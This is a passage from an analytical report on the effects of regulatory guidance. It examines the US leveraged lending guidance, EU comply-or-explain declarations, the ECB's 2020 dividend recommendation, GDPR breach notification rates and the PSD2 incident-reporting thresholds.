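In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then overturn the rule by a joint resolution that becomes law. The three agencies had not sent the leveraged lending guidance to Congress or GAO because they did not consider it a rule.

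They argued that the guidance set no legally binding standards, was neither certain nor final, and did not substantially affect anyone's rights or obligations. In October 2017, GAO agreed that the guidance established no "binding norm" but decided that it was still a rule under the Act. The Act borrows a broad definition of a rule from administrative law: an agency statement with future effect that is designed to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The guidance met that definition, and none of the Act's exceptions applied.

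GAO's decision that the guidance was a rule meant that the agencies should have given Congress a chance to reject it. The decision did not oblige banks to follow the guidance. On GAO's reading, the guidance had never taken effect, because a rule can't do so until Congress has received it. But the agencies had supervised banks under it for more than four years, and large banks had changed their lending in that time.

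The agencies left the guidance in place after the decision. They later issued rules on the limited role of supervisory guidance, but Mayer Brown's *Leveraged lending guidance withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in November 2025 that examiners had continued to enforce the guidance. The members also wrote that it had made bank credit harder to obtain and had been ineffective at managing the risks of truly highly leveraged loans. They were arguing for repeal, and their claim about examiners is hard to check because examinations are confidential. The claim is plausible, though, since Parrillo found that the difference between a rule and guidance is intuitive to few people besides lawyers.

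On 5 December 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the 2013 guidance and the 2014 FAQs. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that the agencies called the documents "overly restrictive" and acknowledged that the guidance had helped reduce banks' share of the market and increase lending by nonbanks outside regulatory oversight. The agencies had an interest in justifying the withdrawal, but their description matches what Kim and colleagues found years earlier. It doesn't establish how much of the nonbanks' growth by 2025 the guidance caused, because other factors could also have changed the market over more than a decade.

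The two agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles, which leave each bank to define "leveraged loan" for itself. According to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), examiners will still review how banks choose borrowers, rate risks and set aside reserves for losses, and will adapt those reviews to the size and risk of each bank's lending. Banks no longer have the specific benchmarks, but they still face the supervision that gave them a reason to care about those benchmarks.

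The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal in December 2025, and White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* noted that the Fed had not yet acted on its own. This could allow a second natural experiment if lending recovered at banks that the OCC and the FDIC supervise but not at those under the Fed. But the comparison would be hard to make for the largest lenders, because the OCC often supervises a national bank while the Fed supervises its parent company.

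## European bank supervision: comply or explain, and the 2020 dividend recommendation

A US bank that departs from guidance explains itself privately to an examiner, if at all. In the EU, under a system known as comply or explain, national financial supervisors must say in writing whether they will follow a guideline, and an EU agency publishes their answers. These answers don't show whether banks follow the guideline. The European Central Bank (ECB) gathered better evidence on banks in 2020, when it recommended that they stop paying dividends and asked the largest ones what they had planned to pay.

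### Declarations by national supervisors

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines on subjects ranging from home loans to payment incident reporting. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) does the same for financial markets. Article 16 of each agency's founding regulation allows it to address guidelines to national supervisors and firms.

The EBA usually consults on a draft before its Board of Supervisors approves the final text. The board's voting members are the heads of the national authorities, so the people who must later declare whether they comply have already had a vote on the wording. The EBA publishes the English version after approval, but formally issues the guideline only when all the official language versions are on its website. Each authority then has two months to say whether it complies or intends to comply and, if not, why. Under the standard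 clause in the EBA's *Reporting requirements* (2018), an authority that does not answer counts as non-compliant.

An authority complies with a guideline by building it into its own supervision. According to ESMA's *Compliance and reporting obligations*, it should do so even where the guideline mainly concerns what firms should do. When a bank's supervisor declares that it complies, the EU agency's guideline becomes that supervisor's own policy. The French banks' federation challenged a declaration of this kind in the case that reached the Court of Justice in 2021.

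The EU regulations also directly require firms to "make every effort to comply" with the guidelines, as the Finnish supervisor, FIN-FSA, points out in *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European Supervisory Authorities*. Banks therefore have a legal duty to try to follow guidelines that are not themselves binding. But a bank has to report whether it complies only if the particular guideline requires it. Otherwise, it will probably have to justify a departure only if an inspector notices it.

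Authorities sometimes refuse openly. The National Bank of Slovakia declined to follow a recommendation from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions agency, which works under an equivalent Article 16. EIOPA then published *Questions and answers on the non-compliance of the National Bank of Slovakia*. Because refusal is lawful, much of the pressure to comply comes from having to give reasons that others can read.

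### What the compliance tables record

After the two months, the EBA publishes a table of the answers. The entries below come from its *Confirmation of compliance with guidelines* on checking whether borrowers can afford a loan, its *Guidelines compliance table* (2022) on loan origination, and its *Guidelines compliance table* (2024) on the pay of sales staff.

| Guidelines | Authority | Declaration |
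| --- | --- | --- |
| Creditworthiness checks, issued June 2015 | Bank of Greece | Intends to comply once national legislation or regulation is complete |
| Loan origination, applicable from 30 June 2021 | Bulgarian National Bank | Complies as of 24 July 2020 |
| Loan origination, applicable from 30 June 2021 | National Bank of Belgium, Czech National Bank | Intend to comply by 30 June 2021 |
| Sales staff pay, applicable from 13 January 2018 | National Bank of Belgium | Complies, as notified on 27 February 2019 |

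The Greek entry shows how far a declaration can be from practice. The Bank of Greece said that it intended to follow the 2015 guidelines on creditworthiness once the necessary national rules were in place. The EBA then decided to repeal those guidelines when its broader ones on loan origination began to apply, six years after it had issued the originals. According to the entry, the Bank will now adopt the newer guidelines instead. Greece still appears under the heading "Complies or intends to comply" for guidelines that it apparently never adopted. Greek banks may still have checked borrowers' finances properly, because a binding EU directive on mortgages required it.

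The dates of the other entries are also hard to interpret. In February 2022, the loan origination table still listed the Belgian and Czech authorities as intending to comply by a date that had passed almost eight months earlier. They may have complied on time without updating the entry. Bulgaria declared compliance eleven months before the guidelines began to apply, so there was not yet any supervision under them to check.

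Reported compliance can overstate how much a guideline changes supervision. Suppose that 20 of 27 authorities say they comply, five say they intend to, and two refuse. Grouping the first two answers together, as the EBA's tables do, gives a compliance rate of 25 of 27, or 93%. But if three of the five never act, and inspectors in four of the 20 countries never raise the subject with a bank, the guideline has changed supervision in at most 18 countries, or 67%. Some of those 18 authorities may already have supervised that way before the guideline.

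The EU agencies use peer reviews to check whether national authorities supervise as they declare. Staff from the agency and from other national authorities assess a supervisor's practice. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, ESMA reviewed how the German authorities had applied its guidelines on checking listed companies' accounts. It found weaknesses in how they monitored the market and examined accounts. Each peer review covers a single subject, so for many guidelines an authority's declaration is probably the only public evidence of compliance.

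### The request to stop paying dividends

The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks directly and doesn't depend on national declarations to learn what those banks do. Its ordinary recommendation on dividends, issued in January 2020, varied with each bank's capital. Only banks that fell short of their capital requirements "should in principle not distribute any dividend", according to the ECB's *Recommendation on dividend distribution policies* (2020).

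Ten weeks later, with much of Europe in lockdown, the ECB replaced it with one rule for every bank. Under the *Recommendation of the European Central Bank of 27 March 2020* (2020), banks should pay no dividends for 2019 or 2020 until at least 1 October 2020, make no irrevocable commitment to pay them, and buy back no shares to reward shareholders. The ECB wanted banks to keep the money so they could absorb losses and go on lending.

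Under the recommendation, a bank that considered itself legally required to pay dividends should "immediately explain the underlying reasons" to its joint supervisory team, the officials who oversee it day to day. This was a narrow form of comply or explain, because banks explained in private and the recommendation provided for only one reason for not complying.

| Date | What the ECB recommended |
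| --- | --- |
| 27 March 2020 | No dividends or share buybacks until at least 1 October 2020 |
| 27 July 2020 | The same until 1 January 2021 |
| 15 December 2020 | No payouts until 30 September 2021, or payouts within the lower of two limits: 15% of accumulated profit for 2019 and 2020, or 0.2% of risk-weighted assets |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, adjusted so that riskier ones count for more. Suppose a bank had €100 billion of them and had earned €2 billion over the two years. The profit limit would be €300 million and the asset limit €200 million, so it could pay at most the lower amount, €200 million. In summer 2021, the ECB decided not to extend the recommendation beyond September. According to BusinessNow's *Bank dividends back on the table from last quarter of 2021*, better economic forecasts had made banks' future capital easier to predict, and supervisors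 went back to discussing dividends with each bank.

The ECB also asked national authorities to apply the recommendation to smaller banks as they saw fit. Katsigianni, Klupa and colleagues (2021) report in *System-wide measures on banks' distributions* that most countries used non-binding requests, but Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovenia adopted binding restrictions.

### How many banks complied

The ECB's confidential surveys recorded what each bank had planned to pay before the recommendation and what it did afterwards. Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza (2023), in *Supervisory policy stimulus*, used them to sort 110 large banks:

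| Response | Banks |
| --- | --- |
| Had planned no dividend for 2020 | 35 |
| Had planned a dividend and paid none of it | 53 |
| Paid part of the planned dividend | 11 |
| Paid the planned dividend in full | 11 |

By this count, 88 of the 110 banks (80%) paid nothing. But 35 of those had never planned to pay, so the recommendation could have changed the payouts of only 75 banks. Of these, 64 (85%) cancelled some or all of their dividend. The other 11 paid in full, either before 27 March or because they were already legally committed. The study found no bank that was free to comply but refused. An earlier ECB study made the same payments look like defiance by describing banks that paid in full as having, in effect, "ignored the recommendations".

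Banks had planned to pay €37.2 billion in dividends and had already paid €9.6 billion before the recommendation, according to *A new tool in the box* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023). The remaining €27.6 billion or so is close to the €27.5 billion of retained earnings that Katsigianni and colleagues cite, which was about 35% of the banks' total profits. The longer study by Dautović and colleagues puts undistributed dividends at only €11.8 billion. The difference is probably due to timing, because banks had planned to pay more than half of the outstanding money in 2021.

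These sums equal the recommendation's effect only if banks would otherwise have carried out their plans. They had drawn up those plans before the pandemic, and some would surely have cut dividends without being asked. The United States offers a rough comparison. In April 2020, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that US banks did not need to suspend dividends. When the Federal Reserve first restricted payouts in late June, it capped large banks' dividends at what they had paid in the second quarter (Pablos Nuevo and Pérez Montes, 2022, *Impact of payout restrictions in the wake of the COVID-19 pandemic*). Large US banks were evidently still paying, so many European banks would probably have paid too.

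### Effects on lending

A bank that withholds a dividend can lend the money, set it aside for losses or hold more capital. Dautović, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the benefits of euro area dividend distribution recommendations*, compared 59 banks that had cancelled or cut their dividends with 36 whose plans had not changed. After the recommendation, the first group's lending was about 2.4% higher relative to the second group, and its provisions for bad loans were about 5.5% higher. Total lending fell over the period, so the first group's lending fell less than the second's.

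This comparison could not fully separate a bank's willingness to lend from its customers' need to borrow. If the banks that cancelled dividends happened to serve companies that were short of cash, their lending would have held up anyway. The 2023 study therefore compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same quarter. A hotel chain needs the same amount of cash whichever bank it asks, so a difference in how much its banks lend is more likely to come from their willingness to lend.

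Dautović and colleagues analysed more than six million observations from the euro area's credit register and found that withholding dividends worth 1% of risk-weighted assets raised loan growth by about 4.4 percentage points. The affected banks withheld an average of 0.47% of risk-weighted assets, so the recommendation raised their loan growth by about 2.1 points (4.4 × 0.47). The study adjusted for state loan guarantees, repayment pauses and the ECB's cheap loans to banks. An earlier analysis of Spanish banks by Martínez-Miera and Vegas estimated the effect at 11.9% to 14.5%, but did not adjust for those measures.

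Small and medium-sized companies gained most, and the study found no increase in lending to companies that were already in serious trouble. By the last quarter of 2020 the effect had disappeared. The study found no measurable effect on lending among the quarter of banks closest to their capital limits, although they had complied as fully as the others, probably because they used the money to rebuild capital.

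The estimate has some weaknesses. Most of the comparison banks had planned no dividend, and such banks may differ from those with money to hand out. Before the pandemic, lending at the two groups moved in the same direction but not quite in parallel. Two of the three authors worked at the ECB, whose policy they were assessing.

### Effects on share prices

Complying was expensive for shareholders. Andreeva, Bochmann and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of dividend restrictions on euro area bank valuations*, estimated that the recommendation lowered bank share prices by about 7%, based on a comparison with non-financial companies over the four weeks around the announcement. Shares in banks that would have paid a dividend fell about 12% relative to those in other banks. Investors' new uncertainty about whether supervisors would intervene again explained more of the fall in prices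 than the delay in payment did.

Pablos Nuevo and Pérez Montes reached a milder conclusion from daily prices for 49 European and 49 US banks. They found a significant fall only after the first ECB announcement, and only in some groups of European banks. Larger and less well-capitalised banks lost the most. Investors had largely expected the two extensions.

Share prices also give some idea of how binding investors thought the recommendation was. The ECB published it on a Friday, but shares in dividend-paying banks did not diverge from those of other banks until two business days later, after several large banks had announced that they would comply. Investors who considered the recommendation an order would have had no reason to wait for those announcements.

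### Why compliance was so high

The ECB was dealing with about 110 banks, each already in regular contact with a team of supervisors. No bank could expect the ECB to overlook it, whereas small websites might have expected the French data protection authority to overlook them.

Listed banks also can't pay dividends secretly, so journalists and rival banks could check compliance as easily as the ECB could. To comply, banks only had to withhold a payment, which required no new software or staff. The recommendation was simple and left little to interpret.

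The recommendation also solved a problem that banks could hardly solve alone. If one bank cancels its dividend in a crisis, investors may suspect that it is hiding losses, and its shares fall. Each bank has a reason to keep paying, even if all banks would be safer keeping the money. When every bank stops at once at a supervisor's request, investors learn nothing about any one of them. In the ECB's *Interview with the Financial Times* (2020), when the interviewer suggested that banks would find it easier to have Andrea Enria, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, as a scapegoat, he replied, "If we have to play this role, so be it!"

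Banks that followed the ECB's 2020 dividend recommendation didn't lose customers to competitors by doing so, whereas US banks that followed the leveraged lending guidance did. Both groups were closely supervised, so supervision alone doesn't explain why the European banks responded within days while the US banks took well over a year.

### Binding powers in reserve

In the ECB's *Interview with Bloomberg TV* (2020), conducted on 31 March, Enria said he expected all banks to comply and added, "We can also take legally binding measures if need be." Critics can reasonably object that such a recommendation is voluntary in name only. A bank needs its supervisor's goodwill on many other matters and is unlikely to risk it over a dividend that the supervisor might block anyway. The near-total compliance is consistent with this objection.

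The ECB's powers were narrower than Enria's remark might suggest. Katsigianni and colleagues explain that EU law provided no power to ban dividends across the banking system. The ECB could restrict an individual bank's payouts if the bank had breached its requirements or was likely to within 12 months, or if supervisors had found specific shortcomings in its management and risk coverage. A strong bank could have challenged such a decision in court. But in spring 2020 nobody could forecast loan losses, so the ECB could have argued more easily than usual that a breach was likely.

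Several banks announced on Monday 30 March that they would comply, a day before Enria mentioned binding measures, while others were still undecided, according to BloombergQuint's *ECB Steps Up Pressure on Bank Dividends to Weather Virus Crisis*. The banks' lawyers already knew what the ECB could do, so the early announcements show only that it didn't need to spell out the threat. Banks also had other motives to comply, because they were receiving a good deal of public support and large payments to shareholders would have looked bad.

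The objection is therefore right that the studies measured the combined effect of a recommendation and a powerful supervisor. But the ECB could not have ordered the same result, because it had no legal means of stopping dividends at every bank at once. The reserve power probably mattered most for persuading banks that were still hesitating, and for making each bank confident that its competitors would stop paying dividends too.

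It is uncertain how long this compliance would have lasted. Katsigianni and colleagues warned in 2021 that banks might comply less if the ECB kept extending a measure it could not enforce. By then the ECB had allowed limited payouts, and Agence Europe reported that Enria expected large banks to pay about €10 billion in early 2021. Enria told members of the European Parliament in May 2021 that a permanent power to ban dividends could scare markets, and that banks had largely complied without one, according to MLex's *Binding curb on bank dividends would have drawbacks, EU's Enria says* (2021).

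## Guidance on reporting data breaches and payment incidents

Authorities mostly depend on companies to report data leaks and failed payments, whereas the ECB could see within days whether a bank had paid a dividend. Since 2018, the EU's GDPR has required companies to report breaches of personal data, and its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has required banks and other payment companies to report "major" incidents. Neither law precisely defines which incidents a company must report, so companies have relied on guidelines to decide.

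### The 72-hour rule and its guidelines

Article 33 of the GDPR applies when a security failure leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The organisation doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell the people affected. It must record every breach internally, including those it doesn't report.

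The GDPR does not define when an organisation is "aware" of a breach, or how unlikely a risk must be for the breach to go unreported. A working party of national authorities published draft guidelines on these questions in October 2017 and adopted the final version in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The current version is the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023).

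Under these guidelines, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly, and the 72 hours don't start until it has that certainty. The guidelines also apply the risk threshold to examples, including these:

| Example | Notify the authority? | Tell the people affected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A burglar steals a USB key holding securely encrypted data, and the organisation has a backup | No | No |
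| A power cut of a few minutes stops a call centre from opening customer records | No, but record it | No |
| A bank customer receives someone else's monthly statement | Yes | Only if the risk is high |
| A cyberattack makes hospital records unavailable for 30 hours | Yes | Yes |

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) added more detailed cases, drawing on what authorities had seen since 2018. In one, burglars take two tablets from a children's day-care centre. The centre doesn't have to notify anyone, because the tablets are encrypted, it has a backup, and it wipes them remotely. In another, a thief takes an unencrypted laptop with the details of more than 100,000 customers, and the company has to notify both the authority and the customers. The law firm Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* calls the 18 invented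 cases representative of the firm's experience, but the guidance only "(somewhat) helpful".

A change in guidance alone can change the number of reports. The 2018 guidelines let a company based outside the EU notify only the authority in the country where it had its EU representative. In the March 2023 version, the EDPB told such companies to notify the authority of every country where affected people live. An American company without an EU office that leaked the data of customers in 20 member states would have filed one notification under the old text and 20 under the new one, although the law was the same.

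### One rule, very different numbers

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) collects the number of breaches reported to authorities in the European Economic Area and the UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The figures below cover the year to 27 January 2026.

| Country | Notifications | Per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 223.8 |
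| Denmark | 9,982 | 167.1 |
| Poland | 19,065 | 49.3 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41.0 |
| France | 9,335 | 13.7 |
| Belgium | 1,218 | 10.2 |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4.0 |
| Romania | 249 | 1.4 |

The Dutch rate is 163 times the Romanian one. Several authorities, including the Dutch and German ones, had not yet published full figures for 2025, so DLA Piper extrapolated their counts from the months it had. Authorities also record notifications in different ways. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Of the 31 countries, 27 moved by no more than two places in the ranking from the previous year, which suggests that the national differences are lasting.

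Differences in wealth or in the use of computers can't explain the whole gap either. The Netherlands and Belgium are neighbours with similar economies, yet the Dutch rate is 22 times as high. If Dutch organisations suffered twice as many breaches per head as Belgian ones and detected twice as large a share of them, that would account for a fourfold difference. The Dutch would still have to report 5.5 times as large a share of the breaches they detected. If they reported all of them, Belgian organisations would be reporting about 18% of theirs.

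Earlier national law probably explains part of this. Dutch organisations have had to report data breaches since January 2016, so when the GDPR began to apply, they already had more than two years of practice and an authority used to receiving reports. National authorities also differ in how easy they make it to report, how they respond, and how often they penalise organisations for not reporting.

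All 31 countries have essentially the same rule and started with the same guidelines, so a common text was clearly not enough to make reporting consistent. The guidelines could still have raised reporting everywhere. Without them, Romania might have had 100 notifications instead of 249, and the Netherlands might have had 20,000. The country figures can't show whether they did, because every country had the guidelines and they already existed when the GDPR duty began to apply.

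### Too many reports or too few

The notification rate alone doesn't prove that organisations are hiding breaches or reporting them diligently. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, while an unnecessary notification usually takes a few hours of work. A cautious lawyer will therefore report doubtful cases. DLA Piper writes that authorities "have been inundated with notifications" and want to concentrate on the serious ones. The law firm may not be impartial, because it advises the companies that have to report, but the risk of a fine does give those companies a reason to over-report.

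In a country where the authority rarely investigates, a company could be better off not reporting an incident, because a notification draws attention to a security failure that the authority would probably never have discovered.

Authorities can distinguish under-reporting from a failure to detect breaches, since the GDPR requires organisations to record even the breaches they don't report. An inspector could sample these records in Belgium and the Netherlands and apply the guidelines' examples to each entry. Many serious but unreported breaches in the Belgian records would indicate under-reporting. If those records contained hardly any breaches, the inspector would have to ask whether the organisations had been looking for them.

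The number of notifications is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. If hackers steal staff data from a payroll company that works for 300 employers, each employer may have to notify because it is responsible for its own employees' data, so a single attack can produce 300 notifications. A breach at one large supplier can noticeably change a small country's annual total.

The increase in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Notifications across the surveyed countries rose by 22%, from an average of 363 a day to 443, after several years with little change. The survey's opening page attributes the increase to a rise in cyberattacks, but the survey later says the cause is unclear and suggests media attention and new incident-reporting laws as other possible reasons. New guidance is an unlikely cause, because the EDPB had last revised its guidelines almost two years before the period began.

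### The proposal to report only high risks

The European Commission proposed a higher threshold for reporting data breaches on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus. According to DLA Piper, organisations would have to notify authorities only of breaches that pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would report through a single portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, using a common form, and the EDPB would supply examples of high-risk breaches.

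Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Council now negotiates with the Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations have to notify, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in early November that no obligation had changed yet. Organisations therefore still have to follow the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold.

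If the Commission's version became law, the statistics would still include the hospital attack but usually not the bank statement sent to the wrong customer. The number of reported breaches would fall, perhaps sharply, even if organisations suffered and detected as many as before. It would probably fall most in countries like the Netherlands, if their high totals consist largely of minor breaches.

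### Which payment incidents count as major

PSD2 left more to guidance than the GDPR, which contains its own test of risk that companies could apply even if they ignored the guidelines. Article 96 of PSD2 required payment companies to report major operational or security incidents without undue delay, but the directive didn't define "major". It required the EBA to do that in guidelines and to review them at least every two years. A payment company that ignored the EBA's guidelines had no other official test to use.

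The EBA published the first version in July 2017, and it applied from 13 January 2018. An incident is major if it meets one criterion at the "higher impact level" or three at the "lower impact level". The EBA revised the criteria in June 2021, with effect from January 2022. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, attached the full revised text to the circular in which it adopted them. These are the thresholds that changed:

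| Criterion | 2017 guidelines | 2021 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments affected, higher level | Over 25% of normal volume, or over €5 million | Over 25%, or over €15 million |
| Payments affected, lower level | Over 10% and over €100,000 | Over 10% or over €500,000, and lasting over an hour* |
| Customers affected, lower level | Over 5,000 and over 10% of all customers | Over 5,000 or over 10%, and lasting over an hour* |
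| Malicious breach of systems, lower level | No such criterion | Any such breach counts |

*The hour applies only to operational failures that stop the company from starting or processing payments.

The other criteria stayed much the same. Downtime of more than two hours, reputational damage, effects on other payment companies and the involvement of senior management count at the lower level. Costs above certain limits and effects on more than 50,000 customers count at the higher level.

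The EBA also extended the reporting deadlines. Companies had been sending their first report within four hours of detecting a major incident. The revised text gives them up to 24 hours after detection to classify the incident, and four more hours to report it if it is major. The final report is due within 20 working days of the return to normal, instead of two weeks.

### An outage and a theft under both versions

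Suppose a bank has a million customers and processes two million payments a day. A faulty software update holds up 100,000 payments, worth €8 million, for 40 minutes. The failure affects 40,000 customers, some of whom complain publicly, and costs the bank €100,000. Technicians fix it without involving senior management.

Under the 2017 guidelines, the bank has to report the outage. The €8 million exceeds the €5 million threshold, and meeting one criterion at the higher level is enough to require a report.

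Under the 2021 guidelines, €8 million is below the new limit of €15 million, and 100,000 payments are only 5% of the daily volume, so the bank checks the lower level. The payments exceed €500,000 and more than 5,000 customers are affected, but neither criterion counts because the outage lasted less than an hour. The downtime and security criteria aren't met either, because downtime was under two hours and nobody attacked the system. Only the complaints meet a lower-level criterion, as reputational damage. One is not enough, so the bank doesn't report.

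If the same payments had been delayed for 70 minutes, the payments and customers affected would both have counted. With the complaints, the outage would have met three criteria and again been major.

For some security incidents, the revision had the opposite effect. Suppose criminals steal the login details of 6,000 customers of the same bank and send €600,000 to their own accounts. Senior managers get involved, and newspapers report the theft. In 2021, those last two facts were the only criteria met, because 6,000 customers were far less than 10% of the total, and so were the payments. The bank had no duty to report. From January 2022, the value of the payments, the number of customers and the malicious breach all count as well, which makes five criteria. (The example assumes that the bank is large enough for a €600,000 loss to stay below the limit on costs.)

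PSD2 itself did not change between these two versions of the guidance, so a bank that started or stopped reporting such incidents would have been responding to the guidance alone. This effect is as clear as any in the French or American cases, but it concerns which incidents qualify for reporting. Changing whether a bank has to file a report does not make either customer better protected.

### Trivial outages and silent institutions

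The EBA based its revision on the 5,763 reports it had received by the end of 2019. Its *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020) found that about 95% concerned operational failures and 5% security. Many of the failures were minor, such as temporary glitches or delays in processing a batch of payments. The EBA concluded that the €5 million limit was too low and that the criteria missed some security incidents it wanted reported.

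The guideline itself therefore caused some of the over-reporting, since companies had correctly reported incidents that it should not have covered. They may also have reported others out of caution. The EBA thought companies "erring on the safe side" might explain why they so often ticked both reputational damage and senior management involvement, two criteria that leave a lot to judgement.

Only 38% of banks and about 6% of payment and electronic money institutions had ever submitted a report. Many small firms may have had no major incident to report in two years. But after hearing from a few national authorities, the EBA suspected that some firms didn't fully know the requirements and that others were deliberately not reporting.

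Reporting varied widely between countries here too. Some countries sent a few reports and others hundreds, and the average number per company ranged from less than one to seven over the two years. These figures can't be compared directly with the GDPR ones, which are per head of population. Still, numerical thresholds hadn't made reporting uniform, even though they leave less to interpretation than a test of risk.

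Even companies that did report often departed from the guidelines. They missed deadlines, left fields empty, used their own versions of the form, and failed to report incidents at their outsourcing suppliers. Some incidents stop meeting the criteria once more facts are known, and a company should then reclassify them as non-major. The EBA found that this applied to 27% of reported incidents, and that companies had not updated the classification for about 16%.

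A new threshold can remove trivial reports, but it can't make a firm report if it has never read the guidelines or has decided to ignore them. The EBA recognised this, attributing the lack of reports from so many firms to how they applied the guidelines rather than to the text. It asked national authorities and trade associations to raise awareness.

### The expected fall in reports

The EBA considered setting the threshold for the value of payments affected at €10 million, €15 million or €20 million. It expected these options to cut reports made only because of this threshold by 21%, about 30% and 47% respectively, but to cut total reports by only 2% to 4%. These estimates are consistent if only about one report in ten had depended on this threshold alone, as most reported incidents also met other criteria.

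The European Banking Federation's *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines* made a similar point about its largest members. It welcomed the increase to €15 million but warned that this wouldn't greatly reduce reporting by large banks, because even a short outage at one can affect more than that amount. It suggested a limit of about €25 million for them. The EBA kept €15 million as a compromise between large and small institutions.

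Before the new thresholds applied, the EBA (2021) estimated that all the changes together would reduce the number of reportable incidents by more than 10%. It could calculate fairly reliably which old reports would no longer be necessary, because it had them on file. But companies had never had to report the security incidents covered by the new criterion, so the agency could only guess how many it would add.

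Simply comparing 2021 with 2022 would not fully test the forecast either, because cyberattacks may have become more common and national authorities may have followed the request to raise awareness. A better test would apply the 2017 thresholds to the incidents that companies reported in 2022, using the details on the forms. But it would miss incidents that met the 2017 thresholds and no longer qualified in 2022.

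The consultation also shows the risk of acting on a draft. In October 2020 the EBA proposed the criterion "breach of security measures". Respondents objected that it was too broad and could include unintentional failures, and the EBA replaced it with a narrower test that required malicious action against a company's systems. A bank that had already programmed the draft criterion into its incident software would have had to change the software.

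### Binding rules take over in 2025

The EBA repealed the guidelines on 17 January 2025 (EBA web page, *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2*). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on technology risks across the financial sector, began to apply the same day. A&O Shearman's *EBA repeals guidelines on major incident reporting* (2025) says that DORA sets harmonised reporting duties for banks, insurers, pension funds and others, and removes the PSD2 duty for most payment companies. The thresholds and deadlines are now in binding Commission regulations. Companies still have four hours to report after classifying an incident as major, but they must also report within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The guidelines allowed up to 28 hours in all.

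Lawmakers made this change to create one system for the whole financial sector, not because the guidelines had failed. The Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, a month before the EBA published its findings. The EBA observed that the proposal closely matched its guidelines. For payment companies, the guidelines served as a trial version of the later law, with seven years of reports to learn from.

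The expectation that DORA would replace the guidance also limited what the EBA could ask for. The EBA had wanted every payment company to submit reports in a standardised file. Some respondents said this would require costly changes to their systems, which they would probably have to repeat a few years later under DORA. The EBA dropped the idea for companies and kept it only for reports that national authorities forward to the EBA and the ECB.

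In some countries the guidelines were already more than guidance. The Bank of Italy adopted the revised version as a generally binding act from January 2022, so payment companies in Italy were formally obliged to apply thresholds that were only guidelines at EU level. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, built the guidelines into its supervisory practice, except for a provision that let companies delegate reporting to a third party if their authority agreed.

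The January 2025 change is a poor natural experiment on whether binding rules work better than guidance, because the reporting thresholds, deadlines and range of companies covered changed on the same day as the rules' legal status. For Italian companies, the legal status hardly changed.

### Whether companies found more incidents

Neither DLA Piper's survey nor the EBA's review contains evidence that the guidelines led companies to detect more incidents. The survey counts notifications, and the EBA's findings cover which incidents companies reported, which criteria they relied on and how they filled in the form. Both regimes clearly affected reporting, but an increase in reports could come entirely from incidents that companies would have found anyway.

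Reporting rules and guidance plausibly have some effect on detection. PSD2 required companies to have procedures for detecting incidents, and the GDPR guidelines advise organisations to set up internal processes to find breaches, for example by analysing logs. A bank that has to classify an incident within 24 hours needs to know quickly how many payments and customers the incident affects, and the monitoring it installs for that purpose might reveal other faults.

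But both duties start only when a company knows about an incident, so a company that doesn't look for breaches never faces the 72-hour deadline. Better monitoring would give it more reports to file and possibly more fines. The reporting duty alone therefore gives the company little reason to invest in detection, and could even discourage it from doing so.

Penalties for poor security, however, give companies a reason to detect breaches. In October 2025, the UK's data protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 breach in which hackers stole the data of millions of people. The regulator found, among other failings, that Capita had not responded appropriately to security alerts. Germany's federal data protection authority fined a telecoms company €30 million for weaknesses in how it checked customers' identities, after an investigation that began without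 any notified breach, according to DLA Piper. Both authorities applied the binding duty to keep data secure, so if companies have become better at detecting breaches, these fines are at least as plausible a cause as the notification guidelines.

Companies state on the payment incident forms when an incident began and when they detected it, so a researcher with access could check whether the delay shrank between 2018 and 2024. The result would mostly concern outages, which customers notice within minutes because their payments fail. Customers get no such signal when a database is stolen, and the forms don't cover incidents that companies never discover.

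## The draft EU guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems

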